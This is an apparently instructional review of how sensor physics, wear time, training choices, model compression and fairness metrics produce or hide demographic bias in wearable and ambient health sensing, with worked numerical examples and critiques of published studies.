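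There are also problems with the large gap that Hung and colleagues found. All eight people in the light-skinned group were women, compared with three of the nine in the dark-skinned group, and the dark-skinned group was heavier on average. The figure of 16.5 bpm comes from 26 readings that varied enormously, which suggests that the watch was sometimes close and sometimes far off, as one would expect if the software occasionally lost the pulse. In Kostrna and colleagues' study, the darkest group had only four people, and nobody had the darkest Fitzpatrick type.

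Mulholland and colleagues provide the most useful clue because they also counted missing readings. People with dark skin made up 36% of their participants but accounted for half of the Apple Watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the armband's. They also produced 56 to 62% of the outliers, depending on the device. The team removed the outliers before comparing accuracy, so the finding of little or no difference applies only to the remaining readings. The Apple Watch had only about 2% of its data missing without explanation, but the armband lost 20%. Its manufacturer sells it for monitoring people at work, where a gap in the data could mean missing a dangerous heart rate.

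Merid and Volpe (2023), in *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies*, call pulse sensors "notoriously poor" on darker skin. These studies support concern about particular devices, hard exercise and missing readings, but not so general a claim about heart rate. Merid and Volpe also note that the Fitbit Heart Study, which validated Fitbit's detection of atrial fibrillation, checked for consistent results across age groups but not racial groups. Missing readings would matter for this kind of detection, because a watch that needs several windows of irregular pulse before it alerts the wearer is less likely to collect them from a patchy signal.

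Health conditions can also lower or raise a sensor's accuracy. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a review of reviews, reports that one Fitbit model underestimated heart rate in people with cardiac conditions, while the Apple Watch 4 was more accurate in people with atrial fibrillation than in people without it.

### Movement, sound and radio

An accelerometer measures acceleration equally well on any body, but some people produce less of the movement that the software looks for. If a person's body rises and falls smoothly while walking, the peak acceleration is

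a = (2πf)² × d

where f is the number of steps per second and d is half the height of the rise. Someone walking at two steps per second with d = 2 cm produces about 3.2 m/s². Someone shuffling at 1.2 steps per second with d = 1 cm produces about 0.6 m/s². A step counter that ignores peaks below 1 m/s², so as not to count fidgeting, would miss every step the second person takes.

Older people and people recovering from a stroke often walk this way. A hand resting on a walking frame hardly swings, so a watch on that wrist may record very little movement even when the legs are moving normally. Wheelchair users take no steps, and their pushes have a different rhythm, so the Apple Watch has had a separate setting for counting pushes since 2016. A Parkinson's tremor adds rapid movement that software can mistake for activity. Body size affects how steps convert to distance, because a child takes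 more steps than an adult to cover the same ground.

A high-pitched voice gives a microphone less information about vowels. A voiced sound has most of its energy at multiples of its pitch. A man's voice at 120 Hz has eight of these multiples below 1,000 Hz, while a young child's voice at 300 Hz has three. Speech software identifies vowels largely from the resonances of the throat and mouth, and with fewer multiples it has fewer points from which to locate them. Children's resonances are also higher. A tube closed at one end has its lowest resonance at c/4L, where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. This gives about 500 Hz for a 17 cm adult vocal tract and 780 Hz for an 11 cm child's one. Even in a perfect recording, a child's vowels would therefore differ from the training data of a model trained only on adults.

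Muscle and fat muffle the higher frequencies of heart and lung sounds before they reach a sensor pressed against the chest. Chest hair rubbing on the sensor can sound like the crackling of diseased lungs. Some experimental earphones and phones send out ultrasound and analyze the echoes, but hair absorbs and scatters part of that sound. Hair caught under an earphone can also break the seal with the ear.

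Ambient radio sensors detect reflections from the body. A WiFi receiver registers changes in signals already in the room. Ultra-wideband radar sends very short pulses and times their echoes, and millimeter-wave radar uses wavelengths of a few millimeters to track fine movements. For a radar, the returned power is proportional to σ/r⁴, where r is the distance and σ, the radar cross-section, describes how strongly the body reflects. If a child's cross-section is a quarter of an adult's, the radar's maximum range for the child is only 71% of its range for the adult. A fall detector tested with adults could then miss children at the far end of the room.

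To measure breathing, the sensor tracks the shift in the phase of the reflected wave as the chest moves:

phase shift = 4π × chest movement / wavelength

A 4 mm chest movement shifts the phase of a 60 GHz radar signal (5 mm wavelength) by about 10 radians, but shifts a 2.4 GHz WiFi signal by only 0.4 radians. A shallow 1 mm breath shifts the WiFi signal by only 0.1 radians. Noise is therefore most likely to hide the breathing of small children and people who breathe shallowly, especially with WiFi. Children also move around more, and a few centimeters of movement can hide a few millimeters of breathing. If the software discards windows that contain large movements, it will discard more of children's data. Infants can breathe 30 to 60 times a minute, so a filter that accepts only adult rates would reject their breathing even when the signal is clear.

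Long hair over the chest or back can scatter some of the shortest radio waves, and its swaying adds movement unrelated to breathing. A wheelchair's metal frame strongly reflects radio waves and can obscure the person sitting in it. The size of these effects is harder to predict from physics than their direction because it depends on the antenna, the room and the software. Developers therefore have to measure the effects with the people who will live with the sensor.

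### Hours off the wrist

A device also cannot measure people when they are not wearing it. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,901 Fitbit owners in All of Us, a large US health research program. Men wore the device on slightly more days than women, and people with higher incomes and more education wore it more than others. Black participants wore it for about half an hour less per day than White participants. The share of days on which people wore it was 6 percentage points lower for Hispanic participants than for White participants, and also 6 points lower for people who reported depressive symptoms in a survey than for people who did not.

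Researchers usually discard any day on which a person wore their device for less than ten hours. The rule comes from a US national health survey, where it was meant to ensure that each day's data were representative of a person's activity. But the rule can exclude some groups more than others. If many people in a group wear their watches for nine and a half hours a day, perhaps because they can't wear them at work, researchers discard almost all their data, while a group that averages an hour more keeps most of its days.

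Hurwitz and colleagues report a dramatic example. The standard filter, which also removed days with implausible step counts, excluded 74.4% of days from people with diagnosed major depression and 20.9% from everyone else. They propose ways to rescue these data and compared five approaches by estimating how many fewer steps people with depression take:

- The standard filter gave a difference of 999 steps a day.
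- Keeping every day and adjusting statistically for hours of wear gave 796.
- Dividing steps by hours of wear gave 55 fewer steps per hour.
- Matching days with equal wear gave 402 fewer steps a day, which was not statistically significant, and threw away 93% of the data.
- Lowering the minimum to anywhere between one and nine hours still gave a significant difference, but wear time remained unequal between the groups at every threshold.

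However, the ten-hour rule accounts for very little of the imbalance. The paper's counts show that 57,042 of the 58,732 excluded days from people with depression had no recorded wear. Among days with some wear, the filter removed 7.7% for people with depression and 7.6% for the others. The device also recorded nothing on most of the "rescued" days, so their zero step counts don't measure how far people walked. Steps per hour is a safer measure here because it leaves those days out, though it assumes that people are about as active with the watch off as with it on.

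The depression figures also need checking. People with a diagnosis wore the device on about 60 percentage points fewer days, ten times the difference for people with symptoms. Hurwitz and colleagues attribute this to greater severity, but in another analysis in the same paper, people with mental disorders wore it on more days than healthy participants. Such a large discrepancy may come from how the team counted the days each person could have worn the device.

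Wear time is an estimate. The team counted an hour as worn if it contained any steps, and they acknowledge that this can miss hours when people sit still. It could also miss much of a wheelchair user's day. They suggest using heart rate instead, but that would bring back the optical problem, since hours when the watch lost the pulse on dark skin would count as unworn. All of Us could not easily check for this because, according to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, the program had no data on skin color or tattoos.

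### Matching the repair to the cause

A team can find out which fault is responsible by recording the same people with the device and a reference instrument at the same time, and counting missing readings as well as wrong ones.

If readings are missing or mostly noise, the team has to change how it measures. It can use a brighter light, another wavelength, a better strap or another part of the body. These choices involve trade-offs, such as red light passing through melanin more easily than green but giving less accurate heart rates during movement. If people aren't wearing the device, a longer-lasting battery or a more comfortable band might help. Giving more weight to a group's few good stretches of data cannot recover what the sensor missed, and the people who provided them may not be typical of the group.

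If a sensor produces readings that differ predictably from the reference, the team can correct them or remove the source of the distortion, as the laser oximeter does. A correction requires paired measurements across the full range of skin tones and oxygen levels. It should use measured skin tone, as one experimental wrist oximeter did with some success. Merid and Volpe object to race-based corrections because these treat a social category as a biological one. Such corrections would also be inaccurate, since skin tone varies widely within any racial group.

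If the readings agree with the reference but the model's estimate is still wrong, the sensor is not at fault, and recording more people from the group should help. Calorie estimates may be an example. Kostrna and colleagues found no significant difference in absolute heart rate error between people with low and high body mass index. *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the same 58 people, the error in calorie counts rose with body fat for all four brands and showed no clear relation to skin tone. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the formulas that turn heart rate and movement into calories, although the watches' heart rate readings also agreed somewhat less well with the reference in heavier people.

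The same reasoning applies to an older person with a walking frame whose watch undercounts steps. A second sensor on the ankle gives a reference step count. If the ankle sensor records clear steps while the watch records almost nothing, the step counter needs a sensor somewhere other than the wrist. If the watch records a faint but regular rhythm, a model trained on more people with walking frames could learn to count steps from it.

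## How does a model inherit or enlarge bias in sensed data?

Recording more people from a group helps only if a shortage of recordings caused the model's errors. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, illustrate this with two invented cases. A researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He adds data on more women, but nothing changes, because the model learns from human ratings and the new data contain the same kind of ratings.

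Suresh and Guttag sort the causes of such problems into seven sources of bias by the stage of development at which each arises. An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had six, and the later one added bias from the training itself. A study of step goals looked for all seven in one sensing system.

### Predicting tomorrow's steps

MyHeart Counts is a heart-health study that Stanford University runs through an iPhone app. About 50,000 people enrolled (Hershman, Bot and colleagues, 2019, *Physical activity, sleep and cardiovascular health data for 50,000 individuals*). *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023), led by Sofia Yfantidou, analyzed data from the 4,920 participants who shared their activity data.

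The team studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. It takes a person's step count for each of the past 48 hours and predicts the total for the next day. *UBIWEAR* (Bampakis, Yfantidou and Vakali, 2022) developed this kind of prediction so that apps could set goals to suit each user, since the common default of 10,000 steps is too many for some people and too few for others. Its best model was wrong by an average of 1,087 steps, an error 65% smaller than the best earlier model's.

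To look for bias, Yfantidou's team divided the predictions into high and low activity goals and calculated the disparate impact ratio, which here is the share of one group given high goals divided by the share of another. Women and people with diabetes, joint problems or high blood pressure fared worst. The model passed on inequalities already in the data and in some cases enlarged them.

### What was already in the data

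About one in six participants in the dataset was a woman. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias, which occurs when the data under-represent some of the people who will use the system and the model works less well for them.

A small group also has little influence on the average error. If the model were wrong by 1,000 steps for men and 1,522 for women, the average error over five men and one woman would be 1,087. Someone who saw only that average could not tell that the error was about 50% larger for women than for men.

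*Volunteer Participation in the Health eHeart Study* compared 12,280 participants in another US heart study with a national health survey and found that women were more likely to take part. Even after the researchers excluded everyone recruited through a women's heart-health campaign, the odds of a participant being a woman were 1.6 times as high as in the survey. Black, Hispanic and Asian people were under-represented. A team can therefore probably recruit more women by changing how it recruits, but this does not fix other imbalances in the sample.

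Measurement bias arises when data poorly represent what they are meant to measure, or when the method or accuracy of measurement varies between groups. In MyHeart Counts, for example, participants used their own devices, and ownership of phones and watches differed between groups. A phone counts steps only while someone is carrying it, so it misses steps that a watch would count.

This kind of bias is hard to detect because the recorded steps are both the model's input and its ground truth. Suppose two people each walk 8,000 steps a day, but one leaves their phone in a locker at work, so it records only 5,000. A model that predicts 5,000 for that person will look accurate, and adding data from a thousand more people who leave their phones in lockers would reinforce the error.

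Giving everyone the same device would remove some of the difference. *Assessing the feasibility of using smartphone data to identify risk* describes a British pilot study that used the same app and gave each of its 157 participants an Apple Watch. Participants still had to own an iPhone, and the researchers excluded 48 people who recorded no data. The Apple Heart and Movement Study instead requires participants to own both an iPhone and an Apple Watch. *Deep sleep homeostatic response to naturalistic sleep loss* used sleep recordings from 44,564 of them. Requiring people to own a watch reduces measurement bias by making the measurements more comparable, but the sample becomes less representative because it leaves out people who cannot afford one.

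Even accurate step counts from a representative sample could lead to unfair step goals. People may walk less because their streets are unsafe, they look after relatives or they have treatable pain. A model trained on their records learns their low counts as if they chose to walk less. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and note that more data of the same kind is unlikely to correct it. Over-sampling active people from the disadvantaged group might correct it, but someone would then have to decide how active the group ought to be.

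### What the model adds

Withholding attributes such as sex, age and health conditions from a model does not necessarily prevent bias. The MyHeart Counts model was biased whether it was trained with or without them. This makes sense because the model's input includes 48 hours of step counts. If women's recorded steps are lower on average, the model's predictions for women will be lower too, even without data on sex.

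Training can also widen a gap, which Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. To see one way this can happen, suppose daily steps are normally distributed, with a mean of 7,000 for men and 6,000 for women and a standard deviation of 3,000 for both. If a high goal means 10,000 steps or more, men reach it on 15.9% of days and women on 9.1%, or 0.57 times the men's rate.

Now suppose a model gets both averages right but explains only half of the variation around them. Its predictions will lie closer to the averages than the real totals do, with a standard deviation of about 2,120 steps. It will give high goals to men on 7.9% of days and to women on 3.0%, so the ratio drops to 0.38. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because predicting near the average keeps the expected error small when the real total is uncertain.

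The team also found larger gaps for combinations of attributes than for single ones, but some of these combined groups must have been small. If one in six of the 4,920 participants was a woman and one woman in ten had diabetes, the study would include about 80 women with diabetes. A ratio calculated from so few people is uncertain, and the largest gap among many small groups may be partly due to chance.

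A single model may also be wrong for everyone if the same inputs mean different things in different groups. Two quiet days might be a rest for a healthy runner but the start of a bad week for someone with arthritis. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias and suggest models that take group differences into account. Fine-tuning, a simple form of personalization that continues a model's training on data from one group, can also go wrong. When Yfantidou's team fine-tuned the general model on people with diabetes, the model gave them only low goals.

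That makes the disparate impact ratio exactly zero, though the predictions may well have become more accurate. If few people in a group have very active days, the safest prediction for each of them is close to the group's usual level, so none reaches the cut-off. A person with diabetes who walks a lot would then get the same low goal as everyone else with diabetes.

The harm here depends on using a prediction as a goal. The LSTM estimates how much someone is likely to walk tomorrow, but a goal should reflect how much walking would be good for them. Suresh and Guttag use the term "deployment bias" for this kind of mismatch between the problem a model solves and the way people use it. A forecast of 3,000 steps may be accurate, but an app that congratulates the user for reaching 3,000 doesn't encourage them to walk more. If the user then stops at 3,000, the next forecast will be low as well.

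Periods when a tracker isn't worn can start the same cycle. Hurwitz and colleagues found that people with depressive symptoms wear their trackers on fewer days. Software that counts an unworn hour as an hour without steps would lower their goals without good reason.

### What the ratio can and cannot show

Using the disparate impact ratio in this way assumes that all groups are equally able to be active, an assumption the study explains in an appendix. Fairness researchers call this the "we're all equal" worldview, which holds that any difference between groups in the data comes from unfair circumstances or faulty measurement. The opposing view, "what you see is what you get", is that recorded differences are real.

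Assuming equal walking ability is a reasonable starting point for men and women, but much less so for people with and without joint disease. If arthritis makes long walks painful, even a perfect forecast would produce a ratio below 1. Forcing the ratio up to 1 would give some people goals that could hurt them. A low ratio for this group means its members get fewer high goals, but a doctor would have to judge whether they should get more.

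The ratio also depends on the cut-off for "high", which the study does not state. In the invented example above, the recorded steps gave a ratio of 0.57 with the cut-off at 10,000 steps. With the cut-off at 5,000, men reach it on 74.8% of days and women on 63.1%, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The same step counts therefore fail the four-fifths test at 10,000 steps and pass it at 5,000.

Comparing the ratio in the predictions with the ratio in the recorded data is more informative, provided both use the same cut-off. A drop from 0.57 to 0.38 shows that the model enlarged a difference, whatever caused it. The finding that the model amplified some gaps is therefore stronger evidence against it than a low ratio alone.

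Neither comparison can identify the cause, because phones left in lockers, unsafe streets and painful joints could all produce the same ratio. To separate them, the team would need to give some participants a reference step counter and ask people why they walk as much as they do. It would also help to report whether the model tends to predict too few or too many steps for each group, because the average size of the errors does not show their direction.

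### A test set that looked fair

Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not represent the people who will use a system. Suresh and Guttag give the example of facial analysis, where dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks, so commercial software could fail badly on dark-skinned women and still score well. Reporting only an average can also hide poor performance for a group. Yfantidou and colleagues note that an Apple white paper on its watch's cardio fitness estimates did not mention race and gave only overall results.

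The MyHeart Counts team showed that a carefully balanced test set can also mislead. When they built an "ideal" test set, in which the data looked fair, the model's bias was no longer visible.

To see how this can happen, suppose that 60% of men's days and 30% of women's are highly active. A model recognizes 80% of men's active days and wrongly predicts high activity on 10% of their other days. For women it does worse, with 70% and 20%. A tester then selects data so that half the days in each group are active:

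men: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% high goals

women: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% high goals

The ratio is exactly 1, although the model misses 30% of women's active days and only 20% of men's. Extra false positives for women offset the extra misses. Among the actual users, men would get high goals on 52% of days and women on 35%, a ratio of 0.67.

The balanced set hides bias because it removes the difference in activity between the groups, which the model would pass on to real users, and lets unequal errors cancel out. To make the groups look equal, a tester also has to keep more of the active women and drop many of the less active ones. The model may work worst for the women who were dropped, which this arithmetic doesn't account for.

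Balanced test data are still useful. If the model's error rates were the same for men and women, a ratio of 1 on the balanced set would correctly show that it treats equally active people alike. But this ratio is weak evidence of how the model will treat its actual users, so a developer also needs a representative test set, and error rates for each group on both sets.

### Fitting a model onto a small device

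Watches and earphones have little memory and battery power, so engineers shrink the models that run on them. The choices they make in doing so can change how well a model works for different people. *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2022) examines this effect in keyword spotting, where a device listens for a few set words. Some emergency products rely on keyword spotting to recognize a call for help.

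They used five datasets of spoken words in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, and trained 17,280 models with different combinations of settings. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect recognition and 0 for guessing. For each model, they then compared the score for men and the score for women with the overall score:

reliability bias = |ln(men's score / overall score)| + |ln(women's score / overall score)|

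If the overall score lies between the two groups' scores, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the better score to the worse. A value of 0.04 means that one group's score is about 4% higher than the other's.

Sampling rate is how often the device measures the sound wave. A rate of 16 kHz captures frequencies up to 8 kHz, while a rate of 8 kHz saves power but captures frequencies only up to 4 kHz. Accuracy was lower at the lower rate in all five datasets, and the typical gap between men and women was larger in all but the Kinyarwanda dataset. One possible reason is that women's "s" sounds tend to have more of their energy at high frequencies, which the lower rate cuts off, but the experiment did not test this. Small networks designed for quick responses were also less accurate than standard ones and tended to have larger gender gaps.

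The table shows results for one of the English datasets, Google Speech Commands. The "most accurate" model is the one an engineer would normally choose. The "fairer" model has the smallest gender gap among those within 1.5% of the best accuracy.

| Network and sampling rate | Most accurate: score | Most accurate: bias | Fairer: score | Fairer: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16 kHz | 0.877 | 0.012 | 0.872 | 0.0008 |
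| Standard, 8 kHz | 0.868 | 0.010 | 0.861 | 0.006 |
| Small, 16 kHz | 0.804 | 0.0007 | 0.804 | 0.0007 |
| Small, 8 kHz | 0.778 | 0.041 | 0.775 | 0.002 |

The small network at 8 kHz has the largest gap, about 4%, but the same kind of network at 16 kHz has almost none, so a small network is not always biased.

The choice of input features also affected bias, but no choice was fairer in every case. Engineers can give the network a spectrogram, which records how loud the sound is in each of 20 to 80 frequency bands, or compress it further into 10 to 14 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). MFCCs generally gave better accuracy. But small networks trained on the Google data at 8 kHz favored women when they used spectrograms and men when they used MFCCs. MFCCs reduced the typical gap for German and French but increased it for the other three datasets.

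The Google training data had fewer women than men, but the other four datasets had almost equal numbers of recordings from each. The English, German and French models trained on those balanced datasets still favored men, and the Kinyarwanda models favored women, so unequal numbers cannot explain these gaps. The recordings might differ in quality, accent or background noise, but Hutiri and colleagues did not investigate this.

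Their statistical analysis suggests that the choice of dataset affected bias far more than engineering choices did. Its figures imply that the dataset accounts for about 59% of the variation in bias, and sampling rate alone for about 0.5%. The unusual Kinyarwanda results contribute to the dataset's large share. An engineer with only one dataset can still change the gap by choosing different settings, but a rule learned from English may not work in another language.

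### Pruning

Pruning, a common way to compress a trained network, sets some of its weights to zero. Hutiri and colleagues pruned 169 of their models in 72 ways each, removing between 20% and 90% of the weights. Accuracy and bias typically changed little when up to 50% of the weights were removed, but both could get much worse beyond that, especially in small networks and at the lower sampling rate.

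The effect of pruning depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much the remaining weights can adjust during pruning. With 90% of the weights removed and the lowest learning rate, the typical score fell by more than 0.5 and reliability bias rose by 0.18, enough to widen the ratio between the better and worse scores by about 20%. A learning rate a hundred times higher reduced the damage, as did removing weights quickly at first and then more slowly.

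Part of the increase in reliability bias occurs because the measure gives the same gap between groups more weight when scores are lower. If men score 0.87 and women 0.85, reliability bias is 0.02. If both scores fall by 0.5, to 0.37 and 0.35, it rises to 0.06, although the gap is still 0.02. This effect is too small to explain the whole rise of 0.18, so the absolute gap probably widened in the heavily pruned models too. Those models were also so inaccurate that few engineers would release them.

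Suresh and Guttag cite pruning as an example of learning bias. They attribute this to the network's reduced capacity, which leads it to retain common features and lose rare ones. This may be part of the reason, but bias also rose in datasets with equal numbers of men and women. Even with equal totals, rare accents or ways of speaking could be more common in one group than the other. The two English datasets, which were among the largest, were the least affected.

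Hutiri and colleagues recommend choosing models by accuracy and bias together, as in the "fairer" columns of the table. This adds almost no work, since engineers usually train several models anyway. However, the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Each row of the table shows a choice among 864 models, and the team appears to have used the same test recordings to select and score them. The Google test set has roughly 1,500 recordings of women and 3,700 of men, so chance alone can easily shift the measured gap by a percentage point. The fall from 0.012 to 0.0008 for the standard network at 16 kHz is about that size. The 4% gap for the small network at 8 kHz is harder to attribute to chance, but the model chosen to replace it also needs testing on new speakers to establish how much it reduces the gap.

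## Which group fairness measures make sense for continuous sensor data?

A detector can make each kind of mistake at the same rate in two groups and still fail a common fairness test. Suppose a phone app uses sleep, movement and location data to screen 200 women and 200 men for depression. Sixty of the women and 30 of the men are depressed. The app flags 80% of the people who are depressed and 10% of those who are not, in both groups.

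| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 48 | 24 |
| Depressed and missed | 12 | 6 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 14 | 17 |
| Not depressed and not flagged | 126 | 153 |
| Share of the group flagged | 31% | 20.5% |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 77% | 59% |

Equalized odds holds because the true and false positive rates match, but demographic parity fails, with a disparate impact ratio of 0.66. The positive predictive value (PPV) in the last row, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition, also differs.

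### Why the measures conflict

The share of a group that a detector flags depends on its true positive rate (TPR), its false positive rate (FPR) and the group's base rate:

share flagged = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the rates at which the two groups are flagged differ by 0.7 × (30% − 15%), or 10.5 percentage points. This difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, meaning healthy people are flagged as often as depressed ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that both measures can hold at once only with equal base rates or random selection.

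Making the app flag men and women at the same rate would do harm. To flag 31% of men, it would have to flag 21 more, but only six depressed men remain unflagged, so at least 15 of the new alerts would be false. If it flagged 21 fewer women instead, it could remove at most 14 false alarms, so it would have to stop flagging at least seven women who are depressed.

PPV conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 and that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. With p for the base rate, it is

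FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The men's false positive rate would have to be 4.1% instead of 10% for alerts to be correct as often for men as for women (a PPV of 77%) at the same true positive rate. The app would then be more accurate for men than for women.

Showing users a risk score instead of an alert doesn't avoid the conflict. If 30% of women and 15% of men are depressed, and depressed people score 0.7 on average and others 0.2 regardless of sex, the women's average is 0.35 and the men's 0.275. Calibration requires that among people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% have the condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that when base rates differ, calibration is incompatible with giving both groups the same average score among people with the condition and the same average among people without it.

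Some common performance scores also change with the base rate. In the example, overall accuracy is 87% for women and 88.5% for men, while F1 is 79% for women and 68% for men. The app's error rates are identical for both groups, but accuracy would suggest that it works slightly better for men, and F1 that it works much worse for them. In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing groups in medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against comparing F1 across groups for this reason. Part of the F1 gap that Khayami and colleagues found between younger and older adults could likewise come from how rarely the older adults did certain activities.

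Selecting test data to equalize base rates can hide bias, as the balanced test set did in MyHeart Counts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which resampled data appeared to reach parity but left a disparity of about 10%.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Since a team usually cannot satisfy every measure, it has to decide which errors matter most. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, chose equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates. They were developing a screening tool for primary care, where a clinician still sees the people the tool flags and can correct false alarms, but people the tool misses may get no treatment.

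One study tested depression models on four datasets of questionnaires and health records, none with sensor data. In three of them, the models identified a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men. The gap was 41 percentage points in a US study of 911 young people, 17 points in a US national survey and 11 points in the UK Biobank. Depression was more common in women in these three datasets. A model trained on such data tends to give men lower probabilities, so a single cut-off misses a larger share of depressed men. In the fourth dataset, of French students, there was no sex difference in depression and the gap was not statistically significant.

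Zhang and colleagues also prefer false negative rates for depression sensing, arguing that demographic parity and equalized odds assume similar levels of depressive symptoms across genders. This is a fair criticism of demographic parity but not of equalized odds, which the invented app satisfies even though depression is twice as common among its female users.

Equal false negative rates are not enough, because an app that flagged everybody would miss nobody in either group. A team also needs to report false positives, which matter more in some uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. The harm is milder when a fatigue sensor takes drivers off a shift, but each false positive can still cost a driver a day's pay.

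### Counting people instead of windows

The example counts each person once, but a sensor dataset might contain 20 people with 1,000 windows each. If the correlation between windows from the same person is 0.3, the correction for effective sample size gives

20 × 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) ≈ 67

Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of windows. An analyst who treats all 20,000 as independent will calculate a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the real margin is nearly 10 points. When comparing ten women with ten men, the margin is about 19 points. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that the correlation is rarely known precisely and recommends treating the number of people as the main sample size.

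The choice of unit can also hide a high error rate in a group. Suppose one person contributes 1,000 windows with 10% errors and another contributes 100 windows with 50% errors. The error rate is 14% if every window counts equally and 30% if every person does. Averaging over windows gives more weight to people who wear the device more, and wear time differs between groups. For a questionnaire-based diagnosis, the person is the only sensible unit because all of someone's windows share one label.

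Testing on people the model has not seen also matters. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* used phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities. When the researchers split the records at random between training and testing, the error rate was 2%, regardless of how many people they included. When they tested on new people, it was 27% with two people and 7% with 30. An error rate of 2% leaves little room for a visible gap between groups. The researchers also reviewed 62 clinical studies that used phones or wearables and found that 45% had split their data by record in this way.

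Random splitting inflates scores by different amounts in different studies. *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems* cites research in which it raised activity-recognition scores by about 10%, or 16% with overlapping windows. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) used phones' magnetic sensors to locate people in mines. Their random split overstated precision by 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with a test on a person left out of training.

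Splitting data by participant number can still put the same person in both the training and test data. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist sensors, found this in a dataset where one person had two numbers. Every model was most accurate for this person, classifying 88 to 100% of clips correctly, compared with 38 to 88% for the other five test participants. If this person had been the only older adult in the test data, the models would have seemed to work best for older people.

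An analyst can estimate the margin of error on a gap with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples people. With ten women and ten men, the analyst draws ten women at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same for the men. Each time a person is drawn, the analyst includes all of that person's windows. The analyst then calculates the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which tends to be too narrow with so few people.

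Clustered standard errors are a quicker alternative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains them for language model tests in which several questions share one text. The ordinary formula assumes independent errors. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of results from the same cluster, here the same person. These terms increase the standard error if a person's results tend to fall on the same side of the average.

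A mixed model estimates the gap and the variation between people together:

log-odds of an error in a window of person i = β₀ + β₁ × group of i + uᵢ

Here β₁ is the difference between the groups, and uᵢ is how much harder or easier person i is to measure than the rest of their group. The analyst can add terms for the activity or the device, which a simple bootstrap doesn't allow. But the method assumes that the personal differences follow a normal distribution, which is hard to confirm with only ten people.

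### Small groups and combined groups

A false negative rate depends only on the people who have the condition, and they may be few. If an app misses 3 of 12 depressed men over 60, its false negative rate for them is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 53%. This is a Wilson interval, the kind that Sutariya and Petersen use for such rates. With r for the observed rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, it is

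(r + z² / 2n ± z × √(r(1 − r) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

The method still works when the app misses nobody. With 0 misses in 12 cases, the interval extends to 24%, whereas a bootstrap would always return zero.

The equal error rates in the invented example are uncertain too. The app missed 20% of depressed people in both groups, but with 60 women and 30 men, the true gap could be as large as about 17 points in either direction. Finding no significant difference in a sample this small is weak evidence of fairness.

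Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be before a test can detect unequal treatment. If an app offers counseling to 10% of its users, a group that receives no offers must have at least 35 members for the difference to be statistically significant.

Testing many combinations creates the opposite problem of false findings. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Sutariya and Petersen correct for the number of tests and run fewer of them by comparing each group only with people who differ on every attribute. For example, they would compare women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25. This comparison leaves out young men and older women.

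Another way to estimate performance in small groups, proposed in *Model-based metrics* (2021), is to fit a second model to the entire test set to predict how well the original one performs. The estimates are steadier because they borrow information from other groups. However, if a group differs from the rest in ways the second model doesn't include, the method can smooth away the disparity that the audit is meant to detect.

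### The four-fifths rule and other cut-offs

The four-fifths threshold comes from hiring and is not specific to health or sensors. Its result can also depend on which outcome the analyst counts. In the depression example, the app flags men at 0.66 times the rate of women, which fails the test. But it leaves 69% of women and 79.5% of men unflagged, a ratio of 0.87, which passes.

Comparing groups' rates by their difference instead of their ratio can also reverse the conclusion. Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2, or 20 points, on that difference. The example's gap of 10.5 points is well within that limit, even though its ratio is below 0.8.

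Any fixed cut-off also treats nearly identical results as opposites. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records and decision threshold the same and changed only the numerical precision of the computation. In one analysis, the gap rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501, crossing the cut-off of 0.05. They studied tabular and language models, but engineers also reduce numerical precision to fit models onto watches. In their main comparison, the margin of error already included the cut-off for every verdict that changed.

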